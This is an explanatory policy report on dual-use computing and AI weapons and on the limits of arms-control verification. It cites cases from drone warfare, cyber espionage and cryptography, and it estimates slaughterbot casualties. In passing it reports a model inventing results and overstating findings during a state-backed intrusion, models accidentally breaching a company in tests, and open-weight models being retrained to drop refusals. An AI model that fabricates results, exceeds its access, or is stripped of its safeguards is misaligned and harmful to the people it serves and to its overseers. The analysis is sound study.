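# Whether General-Purpose Computing Can Be Turned into Catastrophic Weapons, and What Arms Control Can Teach About AI Weapons

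## The argument and the terms it uses

General-purpose computing is hardware that can run any program, so its use depends on its software rather than on how it was built. Armed forces put such hardware into drones, missiles and command systems, while farmers, hospitals and phone makers buy much the same chips. This overlap troubles people who work on arms control, the limits that states agree to place on developing, making, holding or using weapons. If new software can turn a harmless machine into a weapon, or a modest weapon into a far worse one, it is unclear what a treaty should ban or an inspector should count.

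ArduPilot, a free drone autopilot program used by hobbyists and farmers, is a small-scale example of the overlap between civilian and military uses. ArduPilot's manual page *Crop Sprayer* describes how to set up a drone to spray liquid fertiliser. The owner connects the drone's flight computer to a ground station, switches on one setting, plugs a pump into an output and assigns that output to the pump. The autopilot then matches the flow of fertiliser to the drone's speed. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service used the same software to guide drones that attacked bomber bases inside Russia, as 404 Media reported in *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*.

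Whole aircraft have also moved from civilian to military use. Ukraine's heavy bomber drones, which now drop anti-tank mines and munitions and cost about $8,500 each, began as adaptations of fertiliser-spreading machines, according to *Putin Exposed by Ukraine's Wicked Witches*, an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). Both uses require hardware as well as software, since the sprayer needs a pump and the bomber needs something to drop.

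### Why one computer can run any program

Most machines can do only what their physical design allows. In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing showed that calculating machines are different. He imagined a simple device that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, following a fixed table of rules. Each rule specifies, for a given state and symbol, which symbol to print, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. Changing the table makes a different machine, such as one that adds or one that prints the digits of pi. But a table can itself be written as a string of symbols, so Turing was able to describe a "universal" machine, whose own table lets it read the table of any other such machine and compute whatever that machine can, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* explains. In modern terms, the tables are programs and the universal machine is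 the computer.

Working computers of this kind were first built after the Second World War. Colossus, the electronic codebreaking machine that British cryptanalysts ran from 1944, stored no programs. To give it a new task, the operator had to change its wiring with plugs and switches, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*. A visitor who understood the wiring could in principle have worked out the task from it. A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in memory, in the same form as its data, so a new task needs only new instructions and the machine looks the same before and after.

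The writer Cory Doctorow (2011) pointed out in *The Coming War on General Computation* that lawmakers can make carmakers leave out hands-free phones and still have cars, but nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the ones lawmakers dislike. A single-purpose "appliance" is usually a full computer with extra software that stops its owner from loading anything else. Doctorow used radio as an example. A powerful software-defined radio can change roles when its owner loads a different program, whereas regulators had always assumed that the factory fixes what a radio can do, so that no one could flip a switch on a baby monitor and interfere with air traffic control.

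Universality describes only what a machine could compute with unlimited time and memory. Some computable functions would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*. A drone's small flight computer can run any program in principle, but it cannot run a very large AI model at a useful speed. Universality also applies only to computing. In a 1948 report, Turing distinguished "controlling" machinery from "active" machinery, such as a bulldozer. A program can let a computer steer a bulldozer, but it cannot give the computer itself the physical ability to move earth.

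### Compute, training and model weights

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a vast set of numbers that no programmer wrote. Training sets these numbers. A computer runs the model on an enormous number of examples, measures how far each output is from the right one, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. The final numbers are called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Compute is the computing work needed to train or run a model, counted in operations such as additions and multiplications. The word also refers to the chips that do this work.

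These ingredients differ in how easy they are to track. Data, algorithms and finished models are intangible and easy to share, whereas chips are physical objects. *Double-edged tech*, a policy brief from the Centre for Future Generations, gives this as the main reason for interest in compute as a point of control, because developers of the most advanced models need thousands of specialised chips, wired together in costly data centres that use a lot of power. Smaller holdings do not stand out. Several American universities, for example, have announced that they own between 100 and 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a type in high demand for AI, for ordinary academic research. Running a finished model once also takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it, so a developer who publishes a model's weights, or has them stolen, has little hope of regaining control of them.

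A general-purpose AI model adds to the computer's flexibility. The same weights can produce a letter, a piece of code or an account of a chemical reaction, depending on what the user types. Brief additional training can change the model's behavior, including the refusals its developer trained into it. Neither change requires different hardware, and typing a new request leaves the software unchanged too.

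An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Its autonomy may lie almost entirely in its software. A drone that waits for its operator to approve a target can carry the same camera, processor and explosive as one that attacks without approval.

### Limits, verification and breakout

Arms control treaties can limit a weapon at different stages. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish treaties that prevent access to the underlying technology, ban the weapon but not the technology, cap the number of weapons, or govern only their use in war. Enemies can agree to such limits because one side's loss in war does not always equal the other side's gain. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, take this idea from the economist Thomas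 Schelling, who saw that both sides may be safer without weapons that tempt either of them to strike first.

An arms limit is worth little to a state that cannot tell whether its rival is complying. Verification is how parties to an agreement check compliance, using satellites, inspectors and instruments. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed another, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz recount that inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads.

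Breakout is a quick move from permitted activity to a banned weapon, before others can respond. A state that lawfully enriches uranium for power stations already owns machines that could enrich it for a bomb, but its neighbours are reassured by the time the remaining steps would take. The interval between inspections has to be shorter than that time. Monthly visits give warning if the steps take several months, but no practical inspection schedule would give warning if they took an afternoon.

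The treaties that matter most for the comparison with AI are these:

| Weapons | Treaty | Limit | How parties check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | All members but five forgo nuclear weapons | International inspectors visit civilian nuclear sites |
| Nuclear | New START (2010; expired February 2026) | Capped American and Russian long-range warheads and their launchers | Satellites, data exchanges and on-site inspections |
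| Chemical | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Bans the weapons outright | A standing inspectorate visits military and industrial sites |
| Biological | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Bans the weapons outright | No inspectorate |
| Conventional | Mine Ban Treaty (1997) and Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions | States report on the destruction of their stocks |

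### Two claims under one name

"Dual use" means having both civilian and military uses. People who apply the phrase to AI may be making either of two claims.

One claim is that a weapon built on general-purpose computers can become far more dangerous through software alone. Suppose an army owns ten thousand strike drones, each of which waits for a human to approve its target. A software update removes the need for approval and lets the drones hunt in coordinated groups. In this case, the drones are already military equipment, a state owns them, and their number is finite, so an inspector would at least know which depots to visit.

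The other claim is that ordinary civilian computers and AI models can become weapons or tools for making them. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022) addresses the most physical form of this danger and calls for measures to stop non-state groups from making very large numbers of weapons out of civilian products. Computers can also contribute to the danger without being built into weapons. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's (VCDNP) guide for diplomats, *Revolution or Evolution* (2026), examines how AI might affect the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over the next five to ten years. The forum essay *AI and Cheap Weapons* goes further and warns that AI could design cheap, highly lethal weapons, and that the falling price of such software would give many people access to means of mass destruction. According to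 the Centre for Future Generations, a state or a malicious group could get a suitable model by building one, repurposing one whose weights are public, or stealing one that its developer keeps closed.

Evidence for the claim about weapons does little to support the claim about civilian technology. An army's ability to make its drones autonomous overnight is irrelevant to whether a language model can help someone make a nerve agent. The two claims also lead to different remedies. Inspectors who worry about drones want to examine the inside of military equipment, while anyone who worries about civilian models has to consider data centres, software companies and perhaps laptops.

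### The argument

Both claims feed the same argument against the possibility of arms control for AI. Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. The dangerous capability lies in software, and that software runs on hardware that also does harmless work.
2. The switch from harmless to dangerous use is fast, cheap and hard for an outsider to see.
3. Some of the uses that a switch makes possible are catastrophic.
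4. Arms control depends on telling weapons from other things and on counting them.

Conclusion: treaties on AI weapons must either fail or reach into ordinary computing.

Premises 1 and 2 are about technology. If both hold, an observer cannot tell what a machine is being used for by examining it, and even a correct finding may be out of date a day later. In treaty terms, breakout would take almost no time and leave no trace.

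Premise 3 needs a fixed meaning for "catastrophic". In this report, a catastrophic attack is one that kills tens of thousands of people or more, either in a single strike or in a coordinated series over a few days. The deaths may come later, and they may come from something the attack sets off, such as an epidemic or a nuclear exchange. The World Economic Forum article foresees large swarms of small autonomous weapons causing tens of thousands and eventually millions of casualties. The threshold used here is close to the low end of that range, though casualties include the wounded. Deaths that accumulate slowly over a war do not qualify. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, reports that Russia loses 35,000 soldiers a month in Ukraine and that drones account for 70 to 80 per cent of its casualties, but those losses come from many separate strikes, most of which kill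 very few people.

Without premise 3, the conclusion would be much weaker, because states often accept imperfect treaties. Even the Chemical Weapons Convention has had violators, and Lamberth and Scharre argue that a partly successful agreement can still reduce suffering and make war less likely. The argument therefore depends on the claim that a single undetected switch could do so much harm that an imperfect treaty would not be worth having.

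Premise 4 is a generalisation from history. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, writes that arms control has relied on tests, quantities or uses that others can observe, and doubts that such methods will work for highly capable AI. Fujimoto and Benz similarly write that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check for themselves, and that no comparable test yet exists to show what harm an AI system might do.

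The conclusion implies that arms control for AI weapons will either fail or be intrusive, and some writers expect each outcome. Ferguson, a technology investor with holdings in Nvidia and many AI start-ups, expects it to fail. The parts of AI weaponry, from drone designs and explosives to chips and downloadable models, are already widespread and fairly easy to hide. States can also conceal or falsify software and training data, so Ferguson considers reliable verification "nearly impossible".

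Others see pressure to restrict ordinary computing, and not all of them welcome it. Doctorow recalled that when the American telecoms regulator first considered software-defined radios, it asked for comment on whether to require locked hardware for all of them. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the website of the AI group fast.ai, warns against following such reasoning to its conclusion. The reasoning is that no one can guarantee that a general-purpose device, such as a computer or a pen, will never do harm, so the only sure way to prevent misuse of AI models is to let nobody use them directly.

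Lamberth and Scharre accept much of the argument but reject its conclusion. They compare AI to electricity and think a ban on all military AI is unworkable, but they hold that states could prohibit particular uses and verify compliance through intrusive inspections or externally visible features, such as a drone's size, weight and payload. They also suggest limits on computing hardware, which would extend a treaty to some ordinary computing.

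## How general-purpose computers and models become weapons

Premises 1 and 2 are that the dangerous capability lies in software running on ordinary hardware, and that the switch to dangerous use is fast, cheap and hard to see. How far these premises are true depends on what has to change for the dangerous use. An army can load a new program onto a drone that already carries a warhead, but someone starting with a civilian drone also needs an explosive. A user of a general AI model may only need to give it a hostile task, without changing the model. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can also retrain it to do things its developer trained it to refuse.

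| What changes | Time | Cost | What an outsider could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in an existing weapon | Minutes per machine | Almost nothing per copy | Test flights, behaviour in combat, code in wreckage |
| Software and a physical payload | Days for one drone; over a year for a large covert strike | Up to thousands of dollars per drone, plus munitions | Purchases, explosives, workshops, vehicles |
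| The task given to a general AI model | Minutes to begin; hours or days for a result | Access to the model and some staff time | The requests, if a company hosts the model; otherwise only the attack |
| A released model's weights | Hours or days | A small fraction of the original training cost | Nothing, if the work happens on private computers |

These figures are rough, and they exclude the time it takes to write and test the software, which can be years. A state that has already done that work in secret could convert its weapons in an afternoon. Any other state would need much longer, and its rivals might notice the tests.

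### Drones in Ukraine

Software was a small part of the work behind Ukraine's strike on Russia's bomber bases. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked five airfields deep inside Russia with small drones. It had smuggled more than 100 of them across the border in modified shipping containers on trucks, according to It's FOSS's *This Open Source Software Was Used in Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia*. Ukraine counted 41 aircraft destroyed or damaged. Footage shows the operators using ArduPilot to set flight paths and manage navigation. 404 Media reported that Chris Anderson, one of the program's original creators, wrote "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago" under one clip.

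The SBU's autopilot was free and had been around for nearly two decades, yet the agency says the operation took more than a year to prepare. Downloading the software would have taken almost none of that time. The agency also had to obtain drones and explosives, modify the containers and move everything close to the airfields. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reports that one of the five attacks failed at this stage, when munitions exploded on the way to the Ukrainka base. These preparations leave physical traces that an outsider could find, but the traces help only if someone looks for them and understands them in time. Russia's security services either missed them or understood them too late.

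Armies reuse civilian data as well as civilian software. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reported a warning in October 2026 from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian adviser on defence technology, that Russia had given its Geran attack drones a navigation system that uses stored Google map imagery. A drone that navigates by terrain depends less on satellite signals, which Ukraine can jam. It is hard to see how anyone could deny the Russian army such images without denying them to everyone else.

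Jamming also gives both sides a reason to automate the attack itself, because a drone that loses its radio link is usually lost unless it can complete the attack alone. Мартищенко's report on Ukrainian forces, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, quotes an enthusiast for the new systems as saying that you may not see a target that the AI has already detected from a kilometre away and is aiming at. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (September 2026), from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, is more cautious. It reports that AI helps drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

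On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. These were the first civilian deaths Ukraine has documented from a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The drone picked its target itself, but people had told it where to go, so some headlines were only partly right to call it fully autonomous.

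The targeting system ran on a Jetson Orin, a small computer from the American chip company Nvidia, which describes it as a low-cost model for civilian robotics and machine vision (Izvestia Ukraine, *Американські мікрокомп'ютери Nvidia виявлено в уламках збитих російських дронів*, 2026). Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but buyers can find it on resale markets (Ruberry, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, 2026). The module was unencrypted, so Ukrainian investigators could read the code that told the drone what to look for (Katola, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, 2026). Outsiders therefore learned what the software did only from wreckage, after people had died, and because of an oversight that the drone's makers can easily correct.

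This conversion took hardware as well as software. Somebody had to buy a computer powerful enough to recognise objects in video and fit it into the drone. Russia had every incentive to hurry, yet after more than four years of full-scale war it was still using a system that observers called experimental. Once the computer is installed, though, later changes need only new code. An army might install such computers for a modest purpose, like navigating under jamming. A software update could then let its drones choose their own targets, provided someone had already written and tested the targeting software.

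### Cyber operations

In mid-September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a group using its general-purpose model, Claude, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Without altering Claude's weights, the group built a framework that ran several copies of the model alongside ordinary security-testing tools, most of them open source.

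Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, making several requests a second at its peak. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack. In one example, finding and exploiting a weakness took the model one to four hours and its human supervisor two to ten minutes. Extracting and sorting data from a database took the model two to six hours and a person five to twenty minutes. The model did roughly 20 to 30 minutes of work for each minute of human work, so a small team could run many intrusions at once.

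Claude also overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, including login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its claims. Anthropic considers this unreliability a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The company could see all this because the attackers were its customers. Over ten days it traced their activity, banned accounts as it found them and warned the organisations affected. But it could see only activity on its own service, and it named none of the victims, so outsiders cannot check its count. A foreign government trying to verify a treaty would have seen none of this activity.

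A year later such methods had spread well beyond one state-backed group. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, across several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use the most prominent attack tool, which was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission in October.

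These tools began as software for defenders, who use them to attack their own systems and find security holes before anyone else does. Criminals can use the same programs unchanged by entering a different target. Running them costs little, because attackers can use cheap open models, whose weights anyone can download, or buy access to commercial models from illegal resellers.

The NCSC found that the weaknesses these tools exploit are not new, and that ordinary security practice would stop nearly everything it has seen. The attacks are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the agency warned that quieter tools may follow. Defenders detect the attack itself, but an arms inspector would want to find the preparation, which happens on somebody else's computer.

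Even the general rise in AI-assisted attacks took time to detect. In September 2026, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, and he warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents to come. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) noted that experts had still not observed a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the increase in AI-assisted attacks to September. If the people best placed to watch needed about two months to recognise a change affecting many organisations, a single system quietly converted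 into a weapon would be much harder to spot.

Some intrusions happened without a hostile user. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means. On 1 December the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute has built. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the testers had not planted a flaw in it for the models to find. A model that can find unknown flaws can help a thief as well as a system's owner, and its developer has no obvious way to train the defensive ability without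 the offensive one.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private, relies on calculations that take an attacker far too long to be worth trying. A better method can shorten them, and a general AI model can do the research to look for one using only the computers it already runs on.

In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic used a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find improved attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that one attack significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other targets a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. The work on HAWK took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK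 and Reduced-Round AES*.

In a more serious joint announcement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards from NIST, the American standards agency, which rest on different mathematics. The companies told the American government before the public. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and they see no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent.

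Few cases illustrate premise 1 better than this one, in which two companies that sell general AI models used software to find flaws that would interest every intelligence service. The case also supports premise 2, because outsiders would have had little chance of learning about the discoveries if the companies had kept quiet. The companies themselves noted that "American labs are not the only research labs", and a laboratory elsewhere could find the same weaknesses and tell nobody. It is unclear whether a practical attack would be cheap, because the public does not know how much computing it would take. An attacker would also have to build the attack and obtain something worth decrypting.

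Flaws take longer to fix than to find. Anthropic and OpenAI are wealthy and knew about the problem before anyone else, but they still do not plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards until the first half of 2027. They had originally planned to take several years.

### Released models and altered models

A developer that keeps its weights private has some control over what people do with its model. Anthropic, for example, could ban the espionage group's accounts. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it would at first give only trusted testers access to the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities. Both companies are now adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used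 cryptography. Illegal resale weakens this control because the reseller stands between the developer and the real user, but the developer can still see the requests and cut off the account.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can run the model on private or rented machines, where the developer can't see requests or close accounts. They can also remove the model's refusals with brief retraining, which looks from outside like any other job on the same chips. Theft of the weights has the same effect, except that the developer may not know it has happened.

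Retraining may not be necessary. The NCSC linked the low cost of recent attacks to open models that are already capable enough. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023), written when only a few companies had advanced models, described those companies' ability to protect their products and the difficulty of obtaining advanced chips as somewhat reassuring. That was fair at the time, but by November 2026 attackers across several sectors had found models that were good enough. Secrecy at the leading companies would also give only temporary protection, because as training methods improve, the price of reaching any given level of ability falls and more organisations can afford to train an equivalent model.

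In 2022, researchers showed how small a change can redirect a drug-discovery program toward chemical weapons. The program proposed new molecules as possible medicines and marked down any it predicted to be toxic. The researchers reversed the scoring to favour predicted toxicity, and in under six hours the program proposed 40,000 molecules, including known chemical-warfare agents and new structures with even higher predicted toxicity. They published the result as a warning and withheld the operational detail.

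A molecular structure describes a substance but doesn't include instructions for making it, so the Ploughshares Monitor overstated the danger when it called the program's suggestions "blueprints". Nobody made or tested any of the 40,000 molecules, so their toxicity was only a prediction, and some might have been harmless or impossible to produce. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* rightly notes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the search and how many candidates it would yield, but not whether those particular molecules were poisonous.

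Attention has since shifted from proposing molecules to making them. In December 2025, advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects for compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, looked at AI programs that plan how to produce a compound. According to the OPCW (2025), such programs could find production routes that avoid the chemicals on the treaty's lists. The advisers raised this partly as an opportunity, because inspectors could run the same programs to learn which new routes to watch for.

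It is less clear than it should be how much today's general models would help a would-be poisoner. In the newsletter *Mind the Chemical Gap*, the commentator osint4cbrne argues that AI safety researchers measure biological risk and wrongly assume it is a good enough proxy for chemical risk. On biological weapons, experts cited by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, caution that chatbots alone do not make complex weapons easy to produce.

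### Where a physical step remains

Espionage and codebreaking take place inside computers, so software alone can adapt a general AI model to either. Software is also enough for a drone that already carries a warhead, a camera and a capable processor. In these cases premises 1 and 2 are close to the truth, as long as the attacker already has software that works. They are least accurate in calling the conversion "fast". Loading a program takes minutes, but Russia's targeting system was still experimental years into a war, and the espionage group had to build its framework before Claude could do most of the work.

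Premise 1 fails for weapons that need physical materials as well as instructions. Installing new software on a crop sprayer, for example, does not make it a weapon. Similarly, a person with a list of toxic molecules still needs the skill, equipment and ingredients to make one of them, and a way to deliver it, before it can harm anyone. The Ploughshares Monitor pointed out that existing controls on chemical weapons apply to these later steps. The controls work the same way whether a chemist or a computer proposed the molecule.

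Automation could make the physical step easier. The OPCW's advisers also discussed "self-driving" laboratories, in which software plans experiments and robots carry them out. A customer who sends instructions to such a laboratory needs less laboratory skill than a chemist does. But somebody still has to supply the ingredients, and the laboratory's owner can review the order and refuse it.

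## Whether such weapons could kill on a catastrophic scale

Premise 3 is that switching from harmless to dangerous use can be catastrophic, which here means killing tens of thousands of people. None of the drone and cyber attacks described so far killed anywhere near that many. The most developed argument that software could kill on that scale concerns small autonomous weapons. It comes mainly from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangerous technologies.

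### The scalable-weapon argument

In *Robots in war*, Russell (2016) explains what autonomy changes by comparing autonomous weapons with Kalashnikovs. A million Kalashnikovs can kill a great many people, but only if a million soldiers carry them, and those soldiers need something close to a whole state to support them. Remotely flown drones have a similar limit because each one usually needs a pilot. Autonomous weapons don't need individual supervision, so a few people could launch a million of them.

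A weapon with no human on board or at the controls can also be smaller. Russell (2022) imagines a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish that carries three grams of explosive and kills at close range. He thinks factories could eventually make them very cheaply, and that an ordinary shipping container could hold a million. The number of people an attacker could kill would then depend on how many weapons it could buy rather than on how many soldiers it could recruit.

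Russell and the institute dramatised the idea in *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film in which tiny drones hunt down politicians and students. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, later estimated the cost of such an attack in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. He supposes that each drone costs $100 to make in bulk, doubles that to cover delivery, and assumes that half of the drones kill someone. That comes to $400 per death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths. For comparison, he cites an estimate that a 100-kiloton nuclear strike on downtown San Francisco would kill 200,000 people. A nuclear warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, on top of billions for development.

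Aguirre also expects people to be more willing to use drones than nuclear weapons. Drones leave a city intact, and their owner can choose victims by uniform or ethnic group, which may ease some moral doubts. Russell adds that a conflict could grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious threshold.

The argument that autonomous weapons could kill on a catastrophic scale is strongest on labour. If a weapon needs no operator, an attacker can launch many without finding people to control them. But the attacker still has to make the weapons, bring them within range and get them past defences and other obstacles, and autonomy helps much less with those tasks.

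### Scharre's reply and the forum objections

Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, called the film "very much science fiction" in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He agreed that the technology existed. His objection, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes, was to four assumptions in the film:

- governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction;
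- no effective defence against them exists;
- governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks.

Scharre called these questionable at best and said chicken wire could defeat the drones in the film. But he accepted that terrorists could turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, and that nobody could stop them from doing so.

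Russell largely agrees about small attacks. He told Breaking Defense (2019) that a working prototype was already possible and that the barrier was mass production. So the two men disagree mainly about whether anyone will make these weapons in huge numbers, and who would then get them.

Russell, Aguirre and two colleagues answered Scharre in a 2018 essay, which the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes at length. They noted that the Switchblade, a small American anti-personnel drone, was already in mass production. They argued that mass-produced drones would probably cost less than AK-47s, and that Islamic State's estimated 2015 budget of $2 billion could have bought millions of them on a black market. On defences, they cited the Blitz, when countermeasures were still no more than 1.5 per cent effective after 40,000 German bomber sorties against British cities.

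The Blitz is a selective example. In 1944 Germany attacked London with V-1 flying bombs, which were cheap and had no pilot, so they resemble drones more closely than bombers do. British defences were destroying most of them by the end of August, but it took about eleven weeks to reach that point, and a city attacked by surprise would have only an afternoon to improve its defences.

Commenters on Aguirre's essay raised practical difficulties. Small drones have small batteries, so a swarm released from one container could threaten only a limited area. At 20 kilometres an hour, it would need half an hour to spread ten kilometres, and the first explosions would send people indoors, where most people already are at any given time. Several launch sites would shorten the distances but require more trucks and accomplices, offsetting some of the labour saved by autonomy. The commenters also argued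 that an order for hundreds of thousands of armed drones would be a large industrial contract, which no terrorist group could place unnoticed. Defenders of the essay largely conceded this last point, but replied that smaller states are more likely to make or buy such weapons, and that weapons leak from states to armed groups.

Choussat (2026) gives the fullest recent answer to the problems that small drones have limited range and that people can shelter from them. A larger aircraft or a container could bring the drones close to a city, where they could land and wait, using far less energy than they would by hovering. In this scenario, residents would be trapped indoors without food or medical help, and people would keep dying for weeks. Those deaths would count towards the threshold used here, but nobody has shown that small drones could trap a city's residents in this way. Choussat estimates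 that a container would hold about 82,700 small drones, about a twelfth of Russell's million.

Choussat argues more convincingly that an attacker willing to kill anyone does not need the targeting skills that armies need. Armies keep humans at the controls partly because software struggles to tell a camouflaged friend from an enemy, or to find the weak spot on an armoured vehicle. Slow progress towards autonomy on the battlefield may therefore be a poor guide to how soon someone could build an indiscriminate weapon.

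### What mass drone use has shown

Scharre was at least partly wrong about production. Ukraine and Russia have deployed millions of small drones, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*. They built them to fight each other's armies, but factories can now make small flying weapons in huge numbers.

Autonomy has moved more slowly. Ukraine's strike on Russia's bomber bases still relied heavily on human direction, according to The Cipher Brief. Some Ukrainian units now fly small groups of drones that coordinate which one attacks first, after a person has chosen the target. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that, as late as August 2026, experts knew of no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target people directly. Russell would probably dispute that, since he cites a UN report that Turkish Kargu drones hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. The Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia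 in July is another borderline case. Russell's argument depends on thousands of weapons being sent out with nobody supervising them, and no army has yet done this, however one classifies these incidents.

Defences against drones work, though far from perfectly. Choussat reports that 75 per cent of some types of drone never reach their targets. Radio jamming accounts for much of this, but it does little against autonomous drones. That leaves nets, guns and interceptor drones. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn found far more ways to stop a drone swarm than a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, and his *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020) cites an inventory of 537 counter-drone systems already on the market.

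Most cities lack this equipment and, unlike soldiers at the front, do not expect to be attacked. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher, called defending cities against small drones "a hard research problem", partly because police cannot carry secret military systems in their cars. Kallenborn suggested in an article for the Modern War Institute that states might hang nets everywhere if slaughterbots became common. Ukraine has already put nets over roads near the front. Nets are cheap, but a city is unlikely to put them up before it has been attacked.

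Even in Ukraine, no known drone attack has killed a thousand people at once. Non-state armed groups remain further from that scale. After rebels sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (Scharre, 2018) predicted, correctly so far, that such groups would launch larger and more autonomous attacks, but not on a scale that would justify calling the drones weapons of mass destruction.

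### A rough casualty estimate

A simple sum shows how much depends on defences:

deaths = drones launched × share that arrive × deaths per arrival

Suppose an attacker launches 100,000 drones at a city and one person dies for every two that arrive, because some drones malfunction, some people survive and some drones target the same person. The share that arrive varies across the table. The table uses 20,000 deaths as the minimum for "tens of thousands" and 200,000 as the toll of the single nuclear weapon in Aguirre's example.

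| Share that arrive | Deaths from 100,000 drones | Drones needed to kill 20,000 | Drones needed to kill 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25,000 | 80,000 | 800,000 |
| 25% | 12,500 | 160,000 | 1.6 million |
| 5% | 2,500 | 800,000 | 8 million |
| 1% | 500 | 4 million | 40 million |

The second row roughly matches Choussat's figure for some drones in Ukraine. In that row, 100,000 drones would fall short of the threshold, but a state that makes millions of drones could easily add more.

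Cost would do little to stop a state. A basic attack drone costs about $500, and Choussat estimates that the module that lets it chase a target without a radio link adds about $500 more. At $1,000 each, the drones needed to kill 20,000 people would cost $80 million if half arrived and $4 billion if one in a hundred did. A middling military power could easily afford $80 million, while $4 billion is twice Islamic State's estimated budget for 2015. Neither figure includes transport and launch.

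The figure of one death for every two arrivals is a guess, and it would fall during an attack as people took shelter indoors. The share of drones that arrive could rise, however, since a very large swarm might exhaust the defenders' ammunition. Kallenborn also distinguishes a true swarm, whose drones share information, from a large number of drones that merely fly at the same time. A group that doesn't share information is much easier to build, but more of its drones would be wasted on the same victims.

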